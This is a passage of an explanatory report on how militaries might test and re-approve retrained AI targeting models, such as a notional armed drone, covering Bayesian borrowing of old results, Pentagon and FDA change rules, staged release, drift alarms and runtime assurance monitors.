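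### Carrying old results to a new version

If testers cannot afford enough new flights, they can try to count some of the old ones. Version 1 succeeded in 42 of 50 trials. Suppose version 2 has flown ten and succeeded in six. A power prior is a Bayesian method that gives the old results a weight α between 0 and 1 (strictly, it raises their likelihood to the power α). If testers start with no other opinion, their best estimate of version 2's success rate is:

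(42α + 6) / (50α + 10)

With α = 0, the old trials don't count and the estimate is 60%. With α = 1, they count in full and the estimate is 80%. With α = 0.2, it is 72%. If the army requires 75%, the decision depends more on the choice of α than on version 2's flight results.

Medical statisticians use power priors to add patients from earlier trials to new ones, with a weight, α, on the earlier patients. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that a wrong weight can bias the estimate and make false positives more likely. The weight is also fixed in advance, so it stays the same when old and new results conflict. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) examined this weakness by using the power prior as a baseline for other methods. Testers could reduce α after version 2 fails four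 of its ten flights, but so few flights give them little basis for choosing the new value.

Borrowing can also look more useful than it is, because favourable old results make a new version more likely to pass whether it is good or bad. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) shows that, in a simple test of a single group, borrowing detects a real effect no more often than an ordinary test with the same false-positive rate. Testers could get the same benefit from an ordinary test by openly accepting a higher risk of passing a bad drone.

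Conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of the guesswork. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied it to software whose replacement engineers believe to be better. Suppose the old software fails with known probability p, and assessors have confidence c that the new software is no worse. Before any tests of the new software, its expected chance of failure could be as high as:

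1 − c(1 − p)

If the old software fails once in 1,000 uses and c is 99%, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the old failure rate. If c is 90%, the bound is just over 10%. It is so high because it covers the worst case, in which a replacement that is worse than the old software always fails. Assessors can lower the bound with tests or further beliefs they can justify.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that old results can mislead even when the new software is certainly better. In a simplified example, suppose testers think it equally likely that version 1 never fails and that it always fails. A single successful flight proves that it never fails. Suppose developers then improve the bad case, so that version 2 either never fails or fails half the time. Version 2 is at least as good as version 1 in both cases, but after one successful flight it still has a one-in-three chance of being the bad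 kind, and its expected failure rate is 17%. Testers who reused their opinion of version 1 would be too optimistic, because the improvement has made the fault harder to catch. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since extended this family of methods to the worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future.

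*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examined a self-driving car whose makers want 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Given a strong initial belief that the engineers have met their goal, version A must drive about 69 million miles without a death. How much further testing the next version, B, needs depends heavily on how sure the assessors are that B is no worse than A.

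| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles for B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, B needs more miles than A did from the start. The belief that B is probably no worse than A is weaker than the belief it replaced, that the engineers met their goal, and A's record doesn't make up for the difference. Beyond a certain point, a longer record for A weakens the case for B, because the better A proves to be, the more likely it is that B is worse.

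### Where retraining breaks the similarity

All of these methods depend on the new version being similar to the old one, or no worse. Littlewood and colleagues accept that evidence transfers well between nominally identical systems in identical environments, but say that this is often hard to demonstrate for software. It is harder still for a retrained model, which has new weights and gives different individual answers even if its score is unchanged. The army also usually retrains because the environment has changed.

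A record of steady improvement doesn't prove that the next version is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a language model that someone infers to be safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one matches their safety scores. Such reasoning depends on how well the tests cover real use, and it can't guarantee future behaviour. The self-driving study notes that updates can bring improvement on average even if some make things worse, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure. According to the study, nobody has yet found a sound argument that a car with machine learning gets safer with every update, though restrictions on training might help to support one.

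Testers can still keep part of the old evidence. The version 1 flights are as informative as before about the battery and the radio link, provided version 2 makes similar demands on them, but less informative about recognition. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes attaching a configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence, so that a change cancels only the evidence that depends on it. He has not tested whether this leads to better decisions. For the drone, it would probably preserve the battery results and cancel most of the recognition results, because those all depend on the weights.

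A more direct check is to run version 2 on the video recorded in version 1's 50 trials and see where the detections differ. If they match in all 40 open-ground flights but differ in half of the woodland ones, testers have some reason to keep the open-ground results and repeat the woodland flights. This works only if the model just draws boxes on the video for an operator. If the model steers the drone, version 2 would have flown somewhere else and filmed different things.

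Defence researchers have worked on borrowing for two decades, mainly to combine different tests of the same equipment. For systems built in stages, the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) suggested full operational tests only after substantial stages and limited tests of how the parts work together after smaller ones, provided the effects of new parts simply add up. A new radio may come close to meeting that condition, but new model weights do not, because they can alter every answer at once.

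In a study of the Army's Stryker armoured vehicle, the National Academies also used prior knowledge to design the operational test, for instance to choose sample sizes. This is a safer use of old results because, if they mislead, the army tests under some of the wrong conditions but still judges the new vehicle or model on its own results.

DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* accepts developmental tests as a source for reliability estimates if they are relevant to operations, and requires testers to decide which information to use. A guide by the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT, 2022) also stresses choosing the prior carefully. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, written for DOT&E by Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), reported that their team had developed Bayesian ways to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results, and planned case studies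 on real programmes for the following year. *Integrated Test & Evaluation*, a page on related work at Virginia Tech, lists a comparison of such methods for developmental and operational tests. Testers can use these methods to combine results from two tests of one vehicle, but to combine results from two versions of a model, they still need to justify how much the earlier version's results should count.

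### What simulation can add

A factory could fly 2,302 simulated missions overnight, enough for the 99.9% row of the first table. Simulation can also cover situations too dangerous or elaborate to stage, such as an attack by 50 enemy drones. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI recommends simulation for finding rare combinations of conditions in which a model behaves badly. It also cites advice from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then check a range of the extreme ones in the real world.

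Automated tests on stored pictures are simpler and cheaper. The CDAO has built a set of tools called JATIC, at first for models that classify images or detect objects in them, as the drone's model does. Some of the tools degrade pictures as a real sensor would, measure drift in a dataset or find likely labelling errors. Developers can connect the tools to a factory's pipeline and run a whole test plan each time they retrain the model. These tests would cover the paired comparisons and the separate scores for each vehicle type, but would not show how a crew behaves once it has stopped trusting the boxes.

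Running more simulated flights reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulator covers each tank in an even layer of snow, while on real tanks the engine melts a dark patch. A model that relies on the patch will do worse in the simulator than in the field, and one that relies on the even layer will do better. Synthetic training pictures carry a similar risk. The guidebook suggests comparing their statistical patterns with those of real pictures and watching for models that do well only on the synthetic ones.

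According to the guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the drone's actual software in real time and feed it realistic sensor data. Any substitute for the real software, operating system or processor may hide important failures. A trustworthy simulation also requires the government to have bought the rights to the software and to keep staff who can fit each new version into the simulator. Testers can save resources by running most flights on a simple simulator and using a more detailed one to check the simple one's assumptions.

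Somebody then has to validate the simulator by comparing its results with live trials. A Pentagon guidebook on modelling and simulation discusses ways to do this when live data cover only a small part of the simulated conditions. The guidebook on testing AI refers testers to it, but warns that these methods do not work for conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour there could change abruptly. Machine-learning models are prone to such changes. So although simulated attacks by 50 drones may reveal a fault worth fixing, a good result is weak evidence of success in a real attack. Freeman and colleagues found that basic validation methods were well established, but that formally accepting a simulation for a particular use was often subjective. They also found that in complex simulations, errors in the model were hard to distinguish from uncertainty about its inputs.

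Retraining can also make a simulator's predictions less reliable. If the simulator predicted version 1's live results well, it probably reproduced the visual cues that version 1 used. Version 2 may use cues that the simulator leaves out, such as the melted patch. Testers should therefore fly each retrained version a few times in the real world and repeat the same flights in simulation. If the simulator is wrong on one flight in five, ten such pairs have an 89% chance of revealing an error. If it is wrong on one flight in a hundred, the chance is about 10%.

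## Rules for deciding which updates need a new approval

Ten paired flights for every release would strain most test ranges, so an army needs a rule for choosing which releases to test this way. The rule must distinguish retrained models that an earlier approval still covers from those that need a new decision. The closest thing to such a rule in American policy is in the directive on autonomous weapons. To apply it here, suppose the army arms the drone and lets it select and strike vehicles without further human input.

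### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to review a modified weapon again only if it differs so much that it falls outside what they approved. Separately, the service must appropriately test every change made after the initial operational test "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded", using automated tools wherever feasible. This testing requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, on every acquisition pathway and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme.

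The directive does not define "critical safety feature". The drone's abort command is surely one, and testers can check it in an afternoon. Its ability to tell a bus from a tank should be another, but a programme could read the phrase more narrowly. The broader reading has support, because the service must also monitor whether changes to the design or the environment call for more testing, so that the weapon continues to avoid unintended attacks.

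The more detailed provisions suit conventional software better than a retrained model. DOT&E can order extra tests of each new or revised operating state. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon can move from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system. The drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. After retraining, it still has all three and can still go from tracking to attacking, but different vehicles may now trigger the attack. A version that attacks buses could therefore have the same matrix as one that does not.

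In 2022, while the Pentagon was preparing the current text, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He called on the department to define how the senior review would handle retraining. No part of the department had attempted the review by then, and he argued that requiring it in full for every retrained model could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. He proposed that the reviewing officials judge the process for producing new training data and the tests used to decide whether an update is good enough, and that they list the new features that would require another review. He compared this with how car industry regulators treat software updates.

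Under Allen's proposal, the drone's programme would need 26 fewer senior reviews a year. But the proposal depends heavily on the tests, because a sound data-collection process can still produce a model with a different set of errors.

The 2023 directive only partly settles which changes need a new review. It doesn't require one for every change, but it never mentions retraining and gives no way to measure whether a difference is substantial. Experts told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group without imposing major new limits. The working group can advise whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when a service or agency requests it. The directive doesn't require a programme manager to consult the group if he or she is sure that the old approval covers an updated version.

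Outsiders also can't learn much from past decisions. The Pentagon disclosed little about how it was carrying out the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Whether an update needs a new approval depends on the scope of the earlier one, so the senior officials could still settle the question case by case by writing into each approval which retraining it covers and what would end it.

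The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. The annual review is new, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out, and would give the department regular chances to add a rule on retraining.

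Much of the debate about the update concerns definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the chain of software that leads from sensors to a strike as a separate weapon system. Under that definition, retraining a model at headquarters could count as a change to the weapon even if the drone itself did not change. The new text could also loosen existing requirements. The presidential memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a letter published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warns against a revision that compresses testing timelines or reduces safeguards.

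### A recent rule for counter-drone weapons

Weapons that shoot down or disable drones now have their own rule on repeat safety reviews. A Pentagon memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memorandum on 28 September 2026 and that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

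ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* omits the word "configuration" from its summary, which matters a great deal for a retrained model. If the configuration includes the weights, every retraining takes the weapon outside the ban and lets safety reviewers examine it again. If it doesn't, the weapon keeps its old clearance until somebody shows that the new weights create a new risk, which would require the kind of testing the rule was meant to avoid.

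### What written guidance gives a programme office

Someone in the programme therefore has to judge what counts as material. In a June 2026 study of the Software Acquisition Pathway, Lugo and Davis of Purdue University examined how much the Pentagon's guidance helps with such judgments. They considered a notional targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator in places with poor communications. They compared it with a program that works out fuel-efficient flight plans from aircraft data, weather and airspace limits. For both, they looked at five concerns: data and the rights to it, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. They coded the guidance on each concern as "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

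For the targeting system, only testing scored "explicit", and only with supplementary guidance from the CDAO. Lifecycle management scored "partial". A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office supports monitoring after purchase, government-controlled test data, and performance standards for new versions. But the guidance contains no standard thresholds for drift and no clear triggers for retraining or re-authorization. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update. The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, whose developers change rules and interfaces.

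Traceability also scored "partial". Programmes have no clear duty to record which data, training settings, weights and installed software belong to each release. Any rule that compares a new version with an approved one depends on this record, because testers must be able to find the approved version and run it again.

One analyst, the author with experience of defence acquisition, made all the coding judgments, so the study can't show whether a second analyst would have agreed. The study covers only planning, so it also doesn't show how often real programmes skip a test they should have run. Its list of principal documents omits the December 2024 instruction on operational testing and the manual on AI. Including them would probably not have raised the lifecycle score, since the manual supplies no triggers and requires each programme to define its own.

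Lugo and Davis recommend that planning documents for AI programmes define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorization. Programmes would then have to write down a rule, but the rule could still be poor.

### Pre-approved change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-developed model for such a document. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans, and it wants to retrain the software on scans from a new make of scanner that hospitals have started buying. Normally the company would need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan and published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

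The plan has three parts, and an army could fill them in for the drone.

| Part of the plan | Stroke software | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain on scans from two more makes of scanner | Retrain on new pictures of vehicle types already on the approved list, with the same camera and the same confidence threshold for steering |
| Test protocol | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 400 withheld pictures of each important vehicle, then fly a set number of live trials |
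| Impact assessment | Judge whether gains on new scanners could cause losses on old ones | Judge whether pictures of tanks in snow could make the model mistake tractors for tanks |

The FDA expects the protocol to cover how the company collects data, retrains the model, measures performance and delivers the update. In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and considers the combined effect of all the changes. If the company follows the plan and the new version meets the pass mark on every test, it can release that version without another submission. If a test fails, or if the company wants the device to detect brain tumours as well, the plan does not cover the update.

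This is close to what Allen proposed, with the important addition that the FDA agrees to the pass marks in the test protocol before anyone knows how the new version will score. Without that agreement, the drone's developers would be strongly tempted to explain away a bad result the night before a release. The requirement of 400 pictures is modest. If the model finds 90% of launchers, a test on 400 pictures measures that rate to within about three percentage points either way, so a pass mark one point below the old score would mean little.

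### British and European approaches

British policy puts more emphasis on who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, as a directive in November 2024. It covers a system from planning to disposal and requires the main defence organisations to have senior officers responsible for AI, so a named person still answers for a model after it is retrained. But JSP 936 calls for effort in proportion to risk and, much like the American manual, appears to let individual teams set the triggers for retesting. A British officer would know who decides whether to retest version 2, but there would be no standard figure to guide the decision.

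Civil aviation regulators are stricter about the model and more precise about approval. The second edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models trained on the ground and excludes those that keep learning in flight. Applicants must define the model's intended operating conditions, such as light, weather and camera, and show that their data represent them. They must also verify the trained model after installing it on its actual hardware.

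EASA classifies a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter to airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A design company with the right approval may classify changes itself and approve the minor ones. A retrained model might well count as a minor change if it only drew a box on a screen, but if the autopilot steered by that box, it would be hard to argue that the new weights had no appreciable effect. This division of authority is probably more useful to an army than the guidance itself, which does not govern military aircraft. The company can act alone on minor changes because the regulator has examined it and can withdraw its privileges.

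*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the German institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armies buy platforms over decades, while the models on them may need updates within hours. Its roadmap calls for a demonstration between 2027 and 2029 of incremental certification, which would approve a change without repeating the whole process. Tests of the full cycle under real operational conditions would follow by 2030. Even on this timetable a working method is years away, and fortiss has a reason to present the goal as attainable because it offers itself as a partner in the work.

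### Assurance cases that change with the model

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. For the drone, the main claim might be that it rarely attacks anything other than a military vehicle. Narrower claims about recognition, navigation and the abort command would support the main claim, each with its own tests. Traditionally, engineers finish the case before approval and revise it occasionally. Several researchers now propose keeping it in a form that developers can update with each release.

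Zheng and colleagues would give each learned component a specification that lists the conditions it assumes and the outputs it should produce. Engineers would version the specification alongside the model and its training data, and revise it as field results came in. When developers added winter images, they would have to change the assumption "no snow on the ground", and that change would show which claims needed new evidence. The researchers still consider certification over a system's lifetime an open research problem.

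Srivastava's R-BED scheme cancels only the evidence that a change affects, and it grades evidence by how independent it is. Under it, an unresolved claim never counts as safe, and a safeguard gets credit only if tests have shown that it works. These rules are sensible because a factory might otherwise mark a claim as "pending" and release the drone anyway. Srivastava has demonstrated the scheme only on an invented AI agent that handles refunds, and he lists seven hypotheses that others would have to test.

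With an assurance case of this kind, testers could see which claims about the drone had lost their support, which a single accuracy threshold cannot show. But developers could automate too much of it. If the pipeline tests the model on the same stored pictures after each retraining and renews every claim that passes, the case will always look complete. Someone other than the developers would need to check whether those pictures still resembled the battlefield.

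### What would have to differ in war

The FDA's method depends on finding out later whether the software was right, which an army often cannot do. Doctors eventually learn whether most of their patients had a stroke, so the company can check the software's answers, but a drone crew may never learn what was under the trees. A military plan would therefore need people to review recorded video at fixed intervals, and permission to release updates should lapse if the reviews fall behind.

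Unlike patients, an enemy can also disguise itself to defeat a change plan. If the drone's plan allows retraining only on vehicle types already on its list, the enemy can mount launchers on civilian lorries, and the plan will then forbid the update the army needs most. An emergency route with narrower permissions would be better than widening the plan to cover any vehicle, which would remove most of its value. A version trained on the new launchers would be allowed to draw boxes around them for an operator straight away, but not to choose targets alone until it had passed further tests.

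The counter-drone memorandum similarly directs officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues, if tests point to low or manageable risk. Directive 3000.09 goes further and allows the senior review to be waived for urgent military need. An interim approval with an expiry date seems safer than a waiver, provided the drone actually loses the permission on that date.

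The plan also has to account for decoys that the enemy places in view of the drones' cameras to corrupt the data used to train the next version. It could limit how much of the new data comes from any one place or week and require analysts to check a sample of the labels. Medical plans also cover data quality but rarely have to assume that someone is trying to corrupt it.

Finally, the FDA is separate from the companies it regulates. An army that writes, approves and applies its own plan can lower a pass mark when troops at the front need drones. At a minimum, officials whose release has just failed under the plan should not be allowed to change it.

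### Losing one point at a time

A change plan can set good pass marks and still fail because it compares the new version with the wrong one. Suppose version 1 scored 95% in its full operational test, and the plan requires a full retest if an update is at least two points less accurate than the previous version. If ten updates each lose one point, none of them triggers a retest, but accuracy falls to 85% and the error rate triples.

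The army can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that went through the full test. The table assumes that the army accepts each retested version, which then becomes the new reference.

| Update | Accuracy | Fall from previous version | Fall from last fully tested version | Full retest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point | No |
| 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points | Yes |
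| 3 | 92% | 1 point | 1 point | No |
| 4 | 91% | 1 point | 2 points | Yes |
| 10 | 85% | 1 point | 2 points | Yes |

The second update now triggers a retest, and the army would carry out five retests over the ten updates, so no loss of two points can go untested. But the accuracy still ends at 85% if officials accept a slightly worse model each time, because the reference falls with it. The plan therefore also needs an absolute minimum. With a minimum of 92%, the army would reject update 4 and keep update 3. Under a related safeguard in American device law, a company that seeks clearance by comparing its new device with an older one must use the version that the FDA cleared, not a later version produced under a change plan.

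The minimum also helps when conditions change. By January, version 1 may find only 60% of snow-covered tanks, so an update that finds 59% would pass any comparison with it. Testers who ran both versions on the new winter pictures would see that neither meets the minimum.

The example assumes that testers can measure accuracy exactly. On 1,000 pictures, an update that has truly lost two points will show a smaller loss about half the time and so won't be retested. Suppose that one version is right and the other wrong on 6% of the pictures. Triggering a retest at a measured loss of one point would then catch about 90% of true two-point losses. It would also send about 10% of harmless updates for retesting, or two or three a year on a fortnightly schedule. These false alarms alone would use up roughly all of the two field trials available to the drone's programme each year, so it would need more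 pictures or a shorter retest.

Accuracy on one type of vehicle can fall even when average accuracy doesn't, so the plan should also set separate minimums for the important types. It should limit negative flips, which are cases the last fully tested version got right and the new version gets wrong. These limits don't cover vehicles that are missing from the test pictures.

### Legal review of a modified weapon

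States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review a weapon under Article 36 to decide whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare". Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy separately requires legal reviews.

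The article doesn't explain when a modified weapon becomes a new one. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed one. Read literally, this would cover every retraining, since new weights modify the weapon. A more workable reading would require a new review only when the change could affect a finding the lawyers relied on. For an autonomous drone, the most important finding is that commanders can direct it at military targets in the conditions where they intend to use it.

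Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Unlike the rule on senior reviews, this requirement is not limited to substantial differences. A retrained model could therefore need a legal review even when it does not need new approval from the three senior officials.

Lawyers would need different figures from those that usually trigger a retest. Suppose version 2 raises overall accuracy from 95% to 96%, but mistakes 12 of 1,000 pictures of civilian buses for tanks, up from two with version 1. A rule based on overall accuracy would let version 2 through. The increase could undermine a legal review based on two mistakes in 1,000, for instance if the army planned to use the drone near a bus depot. It wouldn't make the drone unlawful by itself, since much depends on where commanders use it and what precautions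 they take. The legal review should state the false-alarm rates it relied on, so that testers can send the model back to the lawyers when a rate rises above its limit.

Under the counter-drone memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, which would just fit between fortnightly releases. But the ten days begin only when the lawyers have the necessary information. For a retrained model, that includes its test results on buses, so the time needed for those tests is added to the ten days.

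## Staged release, monitoring and fixed safety limits

Testing before release causes much of the delay, so some developers would rather do less of it and catch the remaining faults in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) already recommends testing after fielding, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It suggests logging data from the fielded system, collecting users' comments and having a "red team" try to make the system fail. It recommends these measures in addition to earlier tests. A programme that used them to replace earlier tests would need a quick and reliable way to detect when a new version had gone wrong. Srivastava argues that a named person must be able to act before the harm exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

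### What an army learns from its own drones

An online shop knows within hours whether customers bought what its model recommended, but a drone crew may never learn what it filmed.

In a peacetime exercise, the army can put a satellite tracker on every vehicle and label the pictures automatically, but the pictures mostly show its own vehicles on familiar ranges. In war, the drones film the vehicles the model needs to recognize, but the correct labels come late or never. With a release every two weeks, late results may again describe a version the army has already replaced.

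Lost drones distort the results further. Suppose 100 drones fly with version 2 and 60 return with recordings, which show that 54 found the target. The success rate among the drones that returned is 90%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, because nobody knows what the other 40 did. The lost drones probably flew the harder missions, against more jamming and gunfire, so 90% is likely to be too high for the whole group. A drone that destroys itself in an attack leaves no recording unless it has sent its video over a working link.

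Even with complete recordings, missed tanks are hard to find. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pictures show a tank and the model finds 40 of them. If analysts check 1,000 of the pictures in which the model drew no box, they should expect to find one of the ten missed tanks. Checking those pictures would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

### Running the new model silently

In silent running, often called shadow mode, version 2 processes the same pictures as version 1, but the crew sees only version 1's boxes. Nobody acts on version 2's mistakes, so this is the safest way to try it in real conditions.

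As with ease.ml/ci, analysts need to label only the pictures on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 pictures, checking those would take about ten hours. That is much better than searching for missed tanks at random, but it won't reveal tanks that both models miss, which may be most of the missed tanks if the enemy has just changed its camouflage.

A small drone may not have the computing power to run two models at once. The army could run version 2 on recordings instead, but it would have recordings only from drones that returned or kept their link. Silent running also doesn't show how crews react to the new boxes, or where version 2 would have steered the drone. If silent running lasts a week, crews flying over the first snow use the older model for another week.

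### Releasing to a few units first

In a staged release, the army installs version 2 on a few drones and extends it to the rest if no serious fault appears. Suppose the army has 1,000 drones that each fly twice a day, and version 2 steers at a friendly vehicle once in 100 flights. If every drone received version 2 at once, the army would expect 20 such faults on the first day. With ten drones in the first stage, it would expect one every five days.

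The ten drones would make 140 flights in a week, which gives a 76% chance of at least one fault. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights, the chance is only 13%. These figures assume that crews recognise every fault. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of discovering the more common fault that week would fall from 76% to 24%.

The first drones must also fly in conditions like those the others will meet. A unit at a training base could fly version 2 for a month without seeing a decoy. A unit at the front would provide better evidence, but its soldiers would bear the risk, and an attack on a friendly vehicle cannot be undone. On an armed drone, version 2 should therefore only recommend targets to an operator during the first stage, the same restriction that applies to an emergency update.

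The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 is a civilian example of what can happen without a staged release. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent information about new threats separately, which it called "configuration data". These updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

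On 19 July 2024 a CrowdStrike configuration update supplied 21 input fields to a program that expected 20. A faulty checking tool let the update through, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online by 29 July. The company also promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small "canary" group, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

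Model weights are also data, and a factory under pressure could easily send them by a quicker route than code. But a staged release would work less well for weights. Sending CrowdStrike's update to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because crashed computers are obvious. A model that misses tanks keeps running, so the first group may not notice the fault.

### Drift alarms and rollback

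A drift alarm compares recent pictures, or the model's recent outputs, with earlier ones. It might track the average brightness of the pictures or the model's average confidence. The comparison needs no labels, so a unit can run the alarm every day, even at the front.

A drift alarm detects change, which may or may not mean more errors, so it is useful for deciding when analysts should look at the pictures but a poor way to judge whether the model is still good enough. Snow can set it off even if the model copes well with snow, while metal cages on turrets alter only a small part of each picture and may not set it off. If the model starts reporting two tanks per flight instead of four, the enemy may have withdrawn half its tanks or the model may be missing half of them, and somebody has to look at the pictures to find out which.

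The alarm threshold is also difficult to set. If it is based on peacetime flights, the alarm might sound almost constantly in war, as units move and the weather and the enemy's tactics change. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends writing down the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, which at least stops people from moving the threshold after an inconvenient alarm. Srivastava also recommends independent testing of the monitors. For the drone, testers could run recordings of caged tanks through the monitor and check whether the alarm sounds.

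Rollback depends on all of this, because somebody must first know that version 2 is worse. Drones that are out of contact are also hard to roll back. They could keep a copy of version 1 so that crews could switch back without a download. The army could also make version 2's permission to attack expire unless headquarters renewed it every few days, but then the enemy could disarm the drones by jamming the link until the permission expired.

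### How runtime assurance works

In runtime assurance, a small, fixed monitor checks each command from a larger component and takes over before the aircraft crosses a set limit. It acts within a fraction of a second, without anyone having to notice a fault. Developers can retrain the larger component without changing the monitor, so the monitor's test evidence remains valid as long as the aircraft and its limits stay the same.

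Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe the logic for an aircraft with a learned autopilot. Suppose the drone has such an autopilot and must stay at least 100 metres above the ground. Many times a second, its monitor could go through these steps:

1. Read the drone's height and vertical speed from instruments, and read the command that the autopilot wants to send.
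2. Predict the drone's path if it obeys that command briefly and then makes a standard recovery, such as levelling out.
3. If the whole path stays above 100 metres, pass the command on unchanged.
4. If any part of it falls below 100 metres, send a safe command instead.
5. Return control to the autopilot once the drone is clear of the limit.

The prediction in step 2 is necessary because a drone can be above the limit but descending too fast to stop before crossing it. If it is descending at 30 metres per second and can accelerate upwards at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 30²/(2 × 10), or 45 metres, to stop descending. At a height of 140 metres, it is only 40 metres above the limit. A half-second delay in the controls would add another 15 metres to the stopping distance.

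Designs differ in how they intervene. A filter changes the autopilot's command u₁ as little as possible, choosing the command u that minimises ‖u₁ − u‖² among those that keep the aircraft within its limits. A switch flies a planned recovery manoeuvre and then hands back control. A latched monitor keeps control until set conditions are met, such as an operator having checked the drone.

The Department of Defense guidebook says that runtime assurance can supervise any algorithm that meets its interface requirements. That makes it attractive for models that developers retrain often. But the guidebook also warns that safe limits are hard to define when several interact, and that the monitor needs its own computing power and testing.

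### The X-62A test aircraft

The best public example is the X-62A VISTA, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's heavily modified two-seat F-16. Machine-learning agents have flown it for the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and for a separate Air Force project.

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched between two projects' algorithms in minutes. The laboratory's own team could update an agent with flight data and fly the new version within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reported that the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That total doesn't show how often developers retrained the agents, since most of a model's behaviour is in its weights.

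The aircraft's "safety trips" stayed the same throughout. This system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. It restricts the aircraft to a smaller range of manoeuvres than an F-16 can fly, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The original flight-control computer keeps running alongside the test system, according to Calspan, a company that works on the aircraft.

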